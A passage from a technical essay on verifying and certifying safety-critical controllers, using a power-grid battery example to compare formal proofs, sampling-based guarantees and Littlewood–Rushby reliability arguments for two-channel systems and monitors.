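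Another option is to write the specification for the whole system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define safety for a self-driving car even though they can't define correct behaviour for the part that recognises objects. Nobody can describe every possible picture of a pedestrian, but stating that the car must not hit one is much easier.

Power grids already have numerical limits for frequency, voltage and current, so a first specification is easy to write. But a controller may satisfy it in a way that engineers would dislike. If developers train the battery's network to minimize wear on its cells while meeting the 0.5 Hz limit, it might learn u = −0.1x, the weakest response of this form that passes verification. Like the capped controller in the previous section, it leaves no margin, but the proof still succeeds because a deviation of 0.49 Hz meets the limit just as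 zero does.

Engineers who want a margin must therefore include it in the specification. For instance, they could require every deviation to fall below 0.2 within ten seconds. The original controller does this in three seconds even with the worst disturbances, but the weaker one fails.

### Opponents who search for the weak point

The case for using proof is stronger when the threat is an attacker rather than an accident. A failure rate is a poor guide to risk once someone searches for the weak point, as with the faulty network in the previous section, but a proof rules out every such weakness within the model.

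Tegmark and Omohundro also argue the converse, that a powerful enough attacker will probably find a way to break any system that lacks a proof. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a statement has no proof from a set of axioms, it is false in some situation those axioms allow. But an attacker may be unable to create that situation. For example, the battery's safety proof would fail if the model allowed disturbances of up to 0.4, but an attacker could not exploit this on a grid where nobody can cause a disturbance above 0.1.

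An attacker can also act outside the model. The battery's proof assumes a nearly correct sensor reading. Suppose the true deviation is 0.5 and the attacker makes the sensor report −0.5. The battery then raises the frequency by 0.25 when it should lower it, and the next deviation is 0.7 even without a disturbance. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, gave false readings by playing back recordings of normal operation while it damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

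Attackers with stolen passwords can also misuse software that has been proven correct. In December 2015, attackers used stolen passwords to log in to the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, which cut off about 225,000 customers. Software that met a specification to obey authorised operators would have obeyed these commands too.

Hardware is a third route. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have exploited its physical properties to break formally verified systems. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which the program has no permission to change. In the battery's network, a single bit stores the sign of each weight. If that bit flips for the first neuron's output weight, the correction for positive deviations changes from −0.5x to +0.5x. Positive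 deviations then grow by 40 percent a second, although the verified file on the developer's computer is still correct.

The defender can respond by enlarging the model. This sometimes takes little extra work. The battery's proof, for example, already tolerates false readings within 0.4 Hz of the truth. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs to the hardware and to add sensors that erase secret keys when someone tampers with a device. They list several open problems, such as how to bound the error when a proof treats a physical device as a computation. They also describe a chip with a hidden capacitor that a rare instruction gradually charges until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's official design wouldn't cover that capacitor.

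Proof is still useful against attackers because it rules out whole classes of attack at once. The defender can then concentrate inspections, locks and spare sensors on the remaining attacks.

### What proof has achieved, and what it cost

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code matched their specification. The proof uncovered more than 140 faults that testing had missed. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors.

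DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried a similar approach on vehicles in its HACMS programme, which began in 2012. At first, a team of professional hackers easily took control of a small commercial drone. Researchers then rebuilt critical software for the drone and for an unmanned Boeing helicopter, using seL4 and programming languages that rule out common faults. The hackers had six weeks to attack the helicopter's system and far more access to it than a real attacker could expect, including control of one non-critical part. They couldn't break out of that part to disrupt the flight.

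The HACMS trials don't quite support Ammann's claim that the project established the feasibility of using formal methods to eliminate all exploitable bugs. Researchers had verified only selected components, and six weeks without a successful attack doesn't show that no exploitable bugs remained. The result is still impressive, because the hackers had succeeded against the earlier software. The proofs covered the security of the software around the flight controls. None of them concerned a learned controller or showed that the aircraft would fly well.

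Klein and colleagues spent about 20 person-years on the seL4 proof and its tools, and about two designing and writing the kernel. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. At the same effort per line of C, a million-line control system would take about 2,300 person-years to verify. They estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would need only six person-years of proof work, which would reduce the figure for a million lines to about 700. Even at the lower rate, operators could realistically verify only a small part of such a system by hand.

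AI is making proofs easier to produce. Ammann reported in early 2025 that the best success rate on miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year. Later that year, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested general-purpose language models on more than 12,000 programming tasks. The models had to write code and prove that it met a given formal specification. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, which automates much of the proof work, but on only 27 percent in Lean, which requires more explicit proofs. On tasks that only required completing proofs in Dafny, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

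These figures come from 2025 models, so they probably understate what AI can do now. But most of the tasks were small, self-contained programs, and success on them doesn't show how much work a proof about a whole kernel or grid controller would take.

The tasks also began with a finished specification. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs, but thinks the hardest work is modelling the world and specifying what is safe. Ammann replies that AI can also help with this by suggesting parts of a model or looking for cases where a specification gives a surprising result, with human experts checking its output. This may well save time, but it is harder to do safely than having an untrusted AI write proofs, where a checker will reject any mistake. No such checker exists for whether a model matches a real grid, so somebody has to notice if an AI leaves out the overvoltage relays.

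### When safe parts make an unsafe grid

Splitting a large system into parts makes it easier to verify, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend proving properties of the parts and combining them into a proof about the whole. They acknowledge that many AI components have no formal specification. The combination can fail even when every part has a specification.

Suppose four owners each connect a copy of the battery to the same grid. Each has a valid proof that their battery, acting alone, keeps the deviation within 0.5. Together the batteries supply −2x, so the next deviation is 0.9x − 2x + w = −1.1x + w. Every correction now overshoots, so the deviation changes sign and grows by a tenth each second. From a deviation of only 0.1, the frequency passes the limit after 17 seconds without further disturbance.

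All four proofs are valid, but each assumes that everything outside its own battery adds a disturbance of at most 0.1. That was true when the first owner connected and became false as others joined. At a deviation of 0.5, the other three batteries supply −0.75.

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), simulates what might happen as AI spreads among the companies on a grid. Some operators generate power and others buy it for consumers. Each receives its own revenue or pays its own costs, and all of them pay a large penalty if total supply and demand don't match. At each step, one randomly chosen operator may change how much it generates or consumes. It usually picks an option with a high payoff but sometimes a poor one.

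In simulations by Tapia and colleagues, operators with AI could consider every possible option, while those without it could consider only options close to their current one. The team ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each level of AI adoption. With a few AI users, the operators' combined payoff rose to its best level and mostly stayed there. As the number of AI users grew, more runs fell into a much worse state, and no run that settled there recovered. The team also gave AI users faster decisions, more reliable communications or a stronger tendency to choose the best option, one at a time, and none of these advantages caused the same decline.

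The wide choice of options caused the damage by making rare mistakes much larger. Operators without AI could make only small errors, which others could correct, but an operator with AI could jump to a very different output, and the next operator might be unable to compensate. RAND's popular summary emphasises that operators without AI struggled to respond to these jumps. The working paper adds that their limited options also made them a stabilising buffer for the system.

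These simulations are weak evidence about real grids. The paper had no formal peer review, and Tapia and colleagues could only partly reproduce the published model they started from. They measured combined payoffs, not voltage or frequency, and nobody had proved any of the simulated operators safe. But the simulations illustrate how a change that helps each operator can harm the whole system once enough of them adopt it.

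Tapia and colleagues suggest limiting the options open to AI. When they restricted every operator to small changes, the runs settled in a stable state. The combined loss there was about a fifth of the loss in the bad state, but more than 60 times the loss in the best runs with few AI users.

For proofs, the equivalent is a contract that limits how each part may affect the others. If the grid operator allows each battery to supply at most −0.125x, four of them together act like the original one, and a single proof covers all four. The operator still has to count the batteries, because thirteen keep the deviation within 0.5, but with a fourteenth it can reach 0.525, even though the first thirteen are unchanged.

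## Can a guarantee state a probability?

A proof can yield a probability if an engineer supplies one for the conditions it assumes. The battery's proof still holds if the disturbance w reaches 0.3, three times the assumed maximum. The chance that the battery breaks its limit in a given year is therefore at most the chance that w exceeds 0.3 at least once that year.

### The same proof with two different tails

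Suppose w is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. A disturbance of 0.3 is six standard deviations from the mean, and the probability that the magnitude of w exceeds 0.3 in any given second is about 2 in a billion. The probability of at least one such disturbance in a year is at most the sum of the probabilities for each second, which is about 0.06.

A Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Under this distribution, the probability that w exceeds 0.3 is e^(−6√2), or about 2 in 10,000.

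| | Normal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that w exceeds 0.3 in a given second | 2 in a billion | 2 in 10,000 |
| Expected seconds a year with w above 0.3 | 0.06 | 6,500 |
| Expected seconds a year with the limit broken, if disturbances are independent | 2 in a trillion | 28 |

The network, the proof and the proved margin are the same in both columns. A few thousand recorded seconds would be enough to distinguish these two distributions near the middle but would provide little information about the tail, as with the loads on a beam.

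Measurements from real grids give little support for the normal distribution. *Non-Gaussian power grid frequency fluctuations characterized by Lévy-stable laws and superstatistics* (2018) uses a family of distributions whose non-normal members have even heavier tails than the Laplace. *Spatio-temporal complexity of power-grid frequency fluctuations* (2021), which analyses recordings from six sites in the Nordic grid, also describes heavy tails in the changes between consecutive readings.

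In the normal case, the bound of 0.06 is tens of billions of times larger than the expected number of seconds in breach. Much of that gap is unnecessary, because the proof allows for a deviation already at 0.5 when the disturbance arrives, and the deviation is usually near zero. But the bound also covers a case that the smaller figure doesn't, in which the same disturbance persists for many seconds, as it might when a bank of cloud moves over a solar region. The deviation then settles at w/0.6, so a disturbance just above 0.3 is enough to break the limit. The bound still holds because adding up the chances doesn't require the seconds to be independent.

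### Certificates that limit the average rise

A barrier certificate can also include the probability directly. The deterministic version guarantees that a function B of the state never becomes positive. The stochastic version limits how fast B can rise on average. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, set out the conditions. B is never negative, is at most η in every starting state and is at least γ in every unsafe state. From every state, it also satisfies

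E[B(x_next)] ≤ B(x) + c,

where E is the average over the disturbance. If c is zero, B is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. A gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game behaves this way.

To derive the bound, imagine a clock that stops when the system first reaches an unsafe state, or after T steps if it never does. B starts at no more than η and rises by at most c per step on average, so its average when the clock stops is at most η + cT. Let p be the probability that the clock stops in an unsafe state. B is at least γ in those runs and never negative in the others, so its average is at least pγ. Therefore

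p ≤ (η + cT)/γ.

When c is zero, T drops out of the bound, which then holds for all time. Samari and colleagues note that requiring c to be zero is usually too strict. In the battery example, even a deviation of exactly zero is likely to be larger a second later.

If B(x) = x², the deviation starts at zero, and w has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, then the average next value of B is 0.16x² + 0.0025, so c is 0.0025. B is 0.25 at the limit, so the probability of a breach within T seconds is at most 0.0025T/0.25 = 0.01T. This bound is 10 percent for ten seconds and is useless from 100 seconds on, when it reaches 100 percent.

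The bound is weak because it uses only the standard deviation, so it must hold for every distribution with that standard deviation. An engineer who knows more about the tail can use a steeper function. For normal disturbances, B(x) = e^(120x) + e^(−120x) gives a bound of about one in a million for a whole year, far better than 0.06. For Laplace disturbances, the average of this function is infinite. Replacing 120 with 26 makes the average finite, but the bound is then about 9 percent for a single hour. If the disturbances exactly followed a non-normal Lévy-stable law, their variance would be infinite and even x² would fail the condition.

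For more complicated plants, researchers train neural networks to serve as these certificates. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes how to train the controller and its certificate together, using a penalty based on bounds over whole regions of states. It covers plants that move continuously under random disturbances. The certificate condition for these plants involves second derivatives, which rules out ReLU networks as certificates because their slope changes abruptly. The method scales much better than earlier ones, but its practical limit is around five state variables.

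### Checking a controller on random runs

Statistical model checking replaces the proof with simulation. The engineer draws starting states and disturbances at random, runs the controller and checks whether each run meets the specification. The method assumes that the runs are independent and that their conditions have the same distribution as the conditions in operation. It works for a network of any size because the engineer does not analyse the weights.

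The result contains two probabilities. The first, ε, is the largest share of future runs that may fail. The second, δ, is the chance that a controller with a higher failure rate would still pass because the sampled runs happened to be easy, so the confidence is 1 − δ. As in the earlier formula for test times, roughly ln(1/δ)/ε runs must all succeed. With ε and δ both at 1 percent, the exact number is 459.

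*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) applies this method to neural networks that control simulated walking robots. The program trains a network on a small set of starting conditions, then tests it in random ones. If the robot falls or scores below a stated minimum, the program adds those conditions to the training set and trains again. It stops when a network passes the whole check, which took well over 1,000 consecutive random runs. The researchers set ε and δ to 1 percent, so they can claim with 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of runs would fail.

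Nineteen of 25 ready-made networks from a public collection failed a separate check for falls alone. This doesn't show that all 19 fall in more than 1 percent of runs, because a single fall is enough to fail the check. A network that falls once in 1,000 runs on average is well within the target but would still fail a check of 1,000 runs about 63 percent of the time.

The certificate that Curcio and colleagues obtained for their humanoid robot's network allows a fall in up to 1 percent of runs, so it doesn't support their claim that the robot never falls, whatever its initial state. On a grid where one run represented one day, the same certificate would allow three or four breaches a year. The humanoid network took about 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors, while standard training methods take 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor. They tested only in simulation and leave physical robots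 to future work.

A procedure that checks one network after another also needs a smaller δ for each check, to keep down the overall chance of wrongly passing a network. If ten networks are each slightly worse than the target, and each has a 1 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is almost 10 percent. Lowering δ to 0.1 percent for each check reduces that chance to about 1 percent, but raises the number of runs per check from 459 to 688.

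### Choosing a design from samples

Statistical model checking judges a finished controller. In the scenario approach, engineers also use the samples to choose the design. They set up an optimisation problem, usually a convex one, and require the solution to satisfy the safety condition for every sample. A theorem then limits how often a new sample will violate the condition. It holds for any distribution, as long as the samples are independent and all come from the same one. Samari and colleagues give a simple formula for a sufficient number of samples:

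N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m),

where m is the number of values the optimisation has to choose. More samples are necessary when m is large, because a flexible design can fit the recorded samples closely and still fail on new ones.

The table compares the number of runs needed to check a finished controller with the number of samples needed to choose ten design values.

| Failure probability ε | Chance of misleading data δ | Runs for a finished controller | Samples for ten design values |
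|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 459 | 2,922 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 billion | 2,292 | 6,606 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 46,050 | 292,104 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 4.6 billion | 29 billion |

Raising the confidence of a certificate takes far fewer extra runs than lowering the failure probability it guarantees. For a finished controller, reducing δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion multiplies the required runs by only five, whereas reducing ε by a factor of 100 multiplies them by 100. A certificate with 99.99999999 percent confidence can therefore belong to a controller that fails once in every hundred runs.

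For the battery, an engineer could record disturbances and take the largest as a limit. Because this sets only one value, an exact version of the theorem requires the same 459 samples as before. If the largest sample is 0.2, the engineer can say with 99 percent confidence that w exceeds 0.2 in at most 1 percent of seconds. But 1 percent of seconds is 864 a day. To limit the yearly chance of a breach to 1 percent by adding up the chances for each second, the engineer would need an ε of about 3 in 10 billion, which requires 460 years of independent readings. Without an assumption about the tail, the proof still requires the long test times of ordinary reliability testing.

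*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) combines sampling with barrier certificates. It assumes that the engineer knows the plant's equations but has only independent samples of the disturbance. One of its methods seeks a certificate that holds for every sampled disturbance, then bounds the probability that a new disturbance would violate it. Another uses the samples to estimate the average in the supermartingale condition.

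Wu and colleagues think some earlier work has overlooked a difficulty in estimating that average. A common step, which Samari and colleagues also describe, uses Chebyshev's inequality to limit the gap between the sample average and the true one. The inequality applies to a function B chosen before seeing the samples. But an optimiser that searches thousands of functions for the one with the best sample average will tend to pick one whose sample average is better than its true average. Wu and colleagues therefore say the step needs further justification, and they use bounds that hold for all the candidate functions at once.

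### Ranking a new run among old ones

Of these methods, conformal prediction needs the weakest assumption and the simplest calculation. The engineer scores each of K recorded runs, for instance by its largest deviation. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all K + 1 scores. With 99 recorded runs, the new one has at most a 1 percent chance of having the highest score, so its deviation will stay within the largest recorded one with at least 99 percent probability. In general, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most ε requires at least 1/ε − 1 recorded runs.

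The runs have to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the scores is equally likely. This is a weaker requirement than independence (*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, 2025).

The method needs only 99 runs, compared with 459 for statistical model checking, because its guarantee is weaker. The 1 percent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have recorded. For the particular set recorded, there is a 37 percent chance that new runs will exceed the limit more than 1 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 1 percent again takes 459 runs. Samari and colleagues point out that some variants of conformal prediction do limit this chance.

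Engineers can also use conformal prediction to correct another program's forecasts. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) applies it to a simulated racing car, a simulated pole on a cart and small physical cars, all controlled by networks that see only camera images. A second network predicts the chance that the system will stay safe over the next several frames. Conformal prediction then adjusts this forecast so that events given a 90 percent chance happen about 90 percent of the time.

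### When the data stop matching the grid

All three sampling methods depend on how the engineer collects the data. An engineer could record 459 disturbances one after another in less than eight minutes, but if those minutes fall on a calm afternoon, they amount to little more than one independent sample of the year's conditions. Samari and colleagues say that independent data normally requires a separate run of the system for every sample, which is slow, costly and disruptive. They consider methods that need independent data mainly suitable for simulators.

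A guarantee can also be correct but still allow the event that matters most. In the battery example, the failure of a large power station breaks the limit once a year. An engineer who treats each day as one run has a 28 percent chance of seeing no such failure in 459 days, and would then certify that the limit is broken on at most 1 percent of days. The certificate would be correct, because one day in 365 is only 0.27 percent. Samari and colleagues describe the inability to exclude rare but critical violations as a general weakness of the scenario approach.

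*Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, adds that probabilistic guarantees are hard to combine in larger systems. If fifty controllers each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 50 percent. If each 1 percent bound also has a 1 percent chance of being based on misleading data, the confidence that all fifty bounds are correct could be as low as 50 percent.

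Conditions also change after the engineer has collected the data. Mao and colleagues warn that new surroundings and accumulated prediction errors can make a calibrated forecast unreliable. They therefore keep adjusting the network that judges safety as new images arrive, without needing labels for those images. In their experiments, this substantially reduced false positives under changed conditions.

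*From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) lists several repairs for conformal prediction. One gives more weight to recorded runs that resemble the new conditions. If hot days made up 10 percent of the records but now make up half of all days, each hot day counts five times as much as before. Reweighting can't help with a kind of heatwave that isn't in the records. Another repair, adaptive conformal inference, widens the limit after a miss and narrows it after a series of successes. It can follow changes that nobody predicted, but it controls the share of misses over a long period and relies on misses to adjust. This is acceptable when a miss is a poor forecast of demand, but less acceptable when a miss is a blackout.

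### Allowing for a set of distributions

Engineers can also make the guarantee hold for a set of distributions, without knowing which one is right. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version that assumes a limit on how far conditions in operation can differ from those in the recorded runs. One measure of this difference is the total variation distance, the largest amount by which the probability of any event can change. If that distance is at most 0.5 percent, an engineer who wants a failure probability of at most 1 percent can calibrate for 0.5 percent, which raises the minimum number of runs from 99 to 199. If the distance could be 1 percent or more, no number of recorded runs is enough.

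Someone still has to justify the limit on the distance. This is difficult because the changes that matter most may be in events too rare to appear in the records.

The bound depends on which distributions the set includes. If the engineer knows only that w has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, Chebyshev's inequality limits its chance of reaching 0.3 to 0.05²/0.3², or 2.8 percent per second. Some distributions with that mean and standard deviation do reach 2.8 percent, so no better bound is possible without more information. A set limited to distributions close to the recorded one gives a much lower figure, but it may not contain the true distribution.

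Imprecise probabilities use a range instead of a single number. Samari and colleagues describe interval Markov models, which divide the possible states into cells and set lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving from one cell to another. Suppose between 1 and 2 percent of days put the grid under stress, and a stressed day leads to a breach with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 percent. The grid would then breach its limit about once every 27 to 274 years. If the target is no more than once in 100 years, an engineer can't yet tell from the data whether the grid meets it. The weakness of these models is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

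A third option is to treat a few chosen disturbances as certain and assign probabilities to the rest. Grid operators already do this with the N-1 rule, which ignores how likely each component is to fail, because they know the size of their largest power station much better than they know when it will fail.

For the battery, suppose a factory may disconnect once a year and push the frequency up by 0.15 Hz. The engineer assumes this happens at the worst possible second. The limit then holds unless ordinary fluctuations alone take the deviation past 0.35 Hz at some point in the year. If those fluctuations are independent and normally distributed, the chance of this is about 0.4 percent. This result doesn't depend on any estimate of when the factory will disconnect, but it does depend on the tail of the distribution of ordinary fluctuations.

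Participants in the NSF workshop worried that exaggerating the worst case could make systems overly cautious and therefore less safe. A battery that kept most of its charge for an unlikely event would have less available for everyday disturbances. The worst case also cannot include some events, such as the loss of the power station, because no controller for this battery can withstand them. The engineer then has to estimate how often the station fails, or rely on other equipment to limit the drop.

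## How can proofs and test results support one reliability claim?

A regulator who wants to know how often a plant will fail dangerously needs a single number based on both proofs and tests. A test record gives an upper limit on a failure rate, but a successful proof gives only a yes-or-no result. An engineer can't enter that result in a fault tree as a failure rate of zero, because the proof may be flawed.

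Around 2000, Bev Littlewood suggested that assessors should state how likely it is that a program has any dangerous fault. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) develops the idea and calls software perfect if it will never fail, however long it runs. Perfection is a stronger claim than correctness, because a correct program only has to meet its written requirements, and those may be wrong. The probability of non-perfection (pnp) is an assessor's probability that the software contains a fault that could ever cause a failure.

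A program's probability of not being perfect (pnp) is an upper limit on its probability of failure on demand (pfd), because only an imperfect program can fail, and at worst it fails on every demand. The same limit holds however long the program runs, so a program with a pnp of 1 in 1,000 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever failing.

A probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000 is too high for many protection systems, so the probability of non-perfection is most useful for a component that backs up another.

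### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider plants with two protective channels, either of which can bring the plant to safety. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system's target was a probability of failure on demand of at most 1 in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might believe it has no design faults.

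Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pfd of A × pnp of B.

The inequality is pessimistic because it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does. The multiplication is valid because B's perfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If an assessor knows that A fails on 1 demand in 1,000, learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the chance that A fails on the next demand.

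With a pfd of 10⁻³ for A and a pnp of 10⁻² for B, the system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵. To show this at 99 percent confidence by testing the whole system would take about 460,000 demands without a failure. To show that A meets its own target would take about 4,600 such demands.

Multiplying two pfds in the same way would be a mistake. Suppose both channels are complex, 1 demand in 100 is difficult, and each channel independently fails on a tenth of the difficult demands but never on an easy one. Each channel then has a pfd of 1 in 1,000, and multiplying gives one in a million. But both channels fail together on a hundredth of the difficult demands, or 1 in 10,000 of all demands, which is 100 times the product. In general, the correct figure is the product plus the covariance between the two channels' chances of failure across different demands. Assessors rarely know that covariance. They don't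 need it with a pnp, because the bound already assumes that B, if it has a fault, fails whenever A does.

The bound doesn't apply to every pair of controllers. Suppose a second battery with a proven controller joins the faulty network from earlier, which supplies +0.3 at a deviation of 0.37. The proven controller supplies −0.185, so the next deviation is 0.333 + 0.3 − 0.185 = 0.448 before any disturbance. A disturbance of 0.1 then pushes it past the limit. The working channel can't make up for the faulty one here because the faulty one acts in the wrong direction. Littlewood and Rushby consider the two-channel arrangement most appropriate for plants with a safe state, such as a reactor that either channel can shut down.

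### Doubts that affect both channels

An assessor doesn't know the exact pfd of A or pnp of B, and doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing, for instance, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also make a fault in B more likely.

Flawed requirements can raise both A's probability of failure on demand (pfd) and B's probability of not being perfect (pnp), and multiplying the average values then gives too low a result. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that the requirements are sound. If they are, both values are practically zero. Otherwise, A's pfd is 0.002 and B's pnp is 0.02. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, and their product is 10⁻⁵. But the average of the product is half of 0.00004, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice as high.

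Littlewood and Rushby avoid asking for a full joint distribution. Their assessor gives three numbers instead. C is the probability of a problem common to both channels, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. If there is such a problem, they assume the system will certainly fail. The other two numbers are the expected pfd of A and the expected pnp of B when there is no common problem. The bound becomes

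C + (1 − C) × (pfd of A) × (pnp of B).

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the limit British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause failures. With 10⁻³ and 10⁻² for the channels, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If both channels improved to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be slightly above 10⁻⁵. Improving either channel further would then barely lower the total unless someone could justify a smaller C.

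Littlewood and Rushby leave open whether this is a reason to distrust claims of extreme reliability or a sign that their simplification is too crude. They also describe Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo's alternative, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 percent confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 percent confident that B's pnp is below 10⁻⁴, can be at least 85 percent confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. This method doesn't need C, but a 15 percent doubt is large for a reactor.

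### Monitors that act when they should not

A second channel can also raise a false alarm and shut down a healthy plant. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to false alarms and to monitors that raise an alarm when an operating controller breaks a safety rule. The rate of undetected failures is at most the controller's failure rate times the monitor's pnp, plus a term for shared parts such as sensors. The rate of false alarms is at most the monitor's pnp for false alarms times the rate at which an imperfect monitor would raise them, plus a term for shared parts.

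Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and its monitor has a probability of non-perfection (pnp) of 1 in 1,000 for both missed failures and false alarms. If we ignore any parts the two share, a dangerous failure goes undetected at most once in 100 million hours. If an imperfect monitor would raise a false alarm every 1,000 hours, the expected rate of false alarms is one in a million hours. If a false alarm did as much harm as an undetected failure, the monitor would reduce the total risk about tenfold, compared with a thousandfold if false alarms did no harm.

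False alarms can do that much harm. In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. A monitor programmed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees a second as impossible had flagged a data connection as faulty and reset it, but the roll rates were real. The monitor met its specification, so a lower pnp wouldn't have helped. The relay near Granada in the Iberian blackout was similar, since it reacted only to the local voltage.

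Littlewood and Rushby treat the choice of what to monitor separately from whether the monitor is perfect. A roll rate or a voltage is a better sign of danger in some situations than in others, so an assessor has to estimate how often it gives the wrong indication.

### How much to doubt a proof

Rushby lists what can go wrong with a proof, to help assessors choose a pnp. One possibility is that the basic requirements or assumptions are wrong, which he thinks is the main cause of failure in safety-critical systems. He nevertheless leaves this possibility out of the pnp for a small backup or monitor, whose requirements come directly from the safety analysis of the whole plant. A mistake in that analysis would undermine far more than the proof, and it belongs in C in the three-number formula.

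Within the proof itself, Rushby worries most about a specification that doesn't mean what its author intended. Anything can be proved from a specification that contradicts itself, but engineers can rule out contradictions by constructing an example that satisfies the whole specification. A specification that is consistent but wrong is harder to notice. Rushby recommends trying to prove some statements that should follow from the specification and some that should not. For the battery, an engineer could check that the proof fails when the allowed disturbance rises to 0.4. If it still succeeds, the disturbance is probably missing from the formula.

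Rushby's next concern is incompleteness, especially the gap between the verified model and the program that runs. Rounding errors and translation faults can enter there, so he wants thorough tests of the final program even after a proof. He ranks unsound tools last among his concerns. All the major verification systems had contained flaws, but he knew of no false result that had reached wider use.

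For a backup channel that needs a pnp of 10⁻⁴, he would allot about 10⁻⁵ to unsound tools and split the rest between a wrong specification and incompleteness. He then judges that careful work could achieve about 10⁻⁴ for each of those two. With the tools included, the total is 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, about twice the target, though his figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

Rushby based this ranking on his own experience with general theorem provers. Neural network verifiers are younger, so an assessor should probably allow more than 10⁻⁵ for them, unless a separate checker confirms the result.

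### Combining prior belief with failure-free tests

Suppose an assessor has examined the proof for a protection system and is 90 percent sure that the system has no faults. The system then handles thousands of demands without a failure. The assessor can update this confidence with Bayes' rule, but only after assigning a prior probability to every possible pfd, and few assessors could justify such a detailed belief.

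Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only part of a prior distribution. The assessor states the few beliefs the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior distribution consistent with them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews and extends the approach.

Let θ be the prior probability of no faults, and suppose the assessor wants to show that the pfd is at most p. A faultless system passes all n tests with certainty. In the worst case, the remaining probability, 1 − θ, belongs entirely to a pfd just above p. Such a system violates the claim, but it is more likely to pass the tests than any worse system, with a probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ. The confidence after n failure-free demands is therefore at least

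θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

For θ = 0.9 and p = 10⁻⁴, reaching 99 percent confidence takes about 24,000 demands. The classical calculation, which ignores the proof, requires about 46,000.

| Prior probability of no faults | Failure-free demands for 99% confidence in a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 68,000 |
| 50 percent | 46,000 |
| 70 percent | 37,000 |
| 90 percent | 24,000 |
| 95 percent | 16,500 |

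A proof that makes an assessor 90 percent sure that the system has no faults saves about half the tests that the classical calculation requires. An assessor who starts at 50 percent needs about as many tests as in that calculation, and a more sceptical one needs more. The formula applies only if no test fails. A single failure proves that the system has a fault, so the prior belief that it had none no longer helps.

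Successful tests raise confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is small, but they may not raise confidence that the system is perfect. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains that a long run of successes could also come from a faulty program with an extremely small pfd. In the worst case, even an endless run of successes does not raise confidence in perfection. This is a problem for the two-channel bound, which uses the probability of non-perfection (pnp).

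They propose replacing perfection with "quasi-perfection", a probability of failure on demand (pfd) so small that the system will probably never fail in its lifetime. A reactor protection system, for example, might face two demands a year for 50 years. With a pfd of 10⁻⁴, it would have a 99 percent chance of handling all 100. Quasi-perfection adds a term to the two-channel bound that is almost equal to this small pfd. If the term is 10⁻⁴, it is ten times the 10⁻⁵ from the earlier example. To keep the total near 10⁻⁵, an assessor has to show that B's pfd is nearer 10⁻⁶, which takes about a hundred times as many tests.

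### When more successes lower confidence

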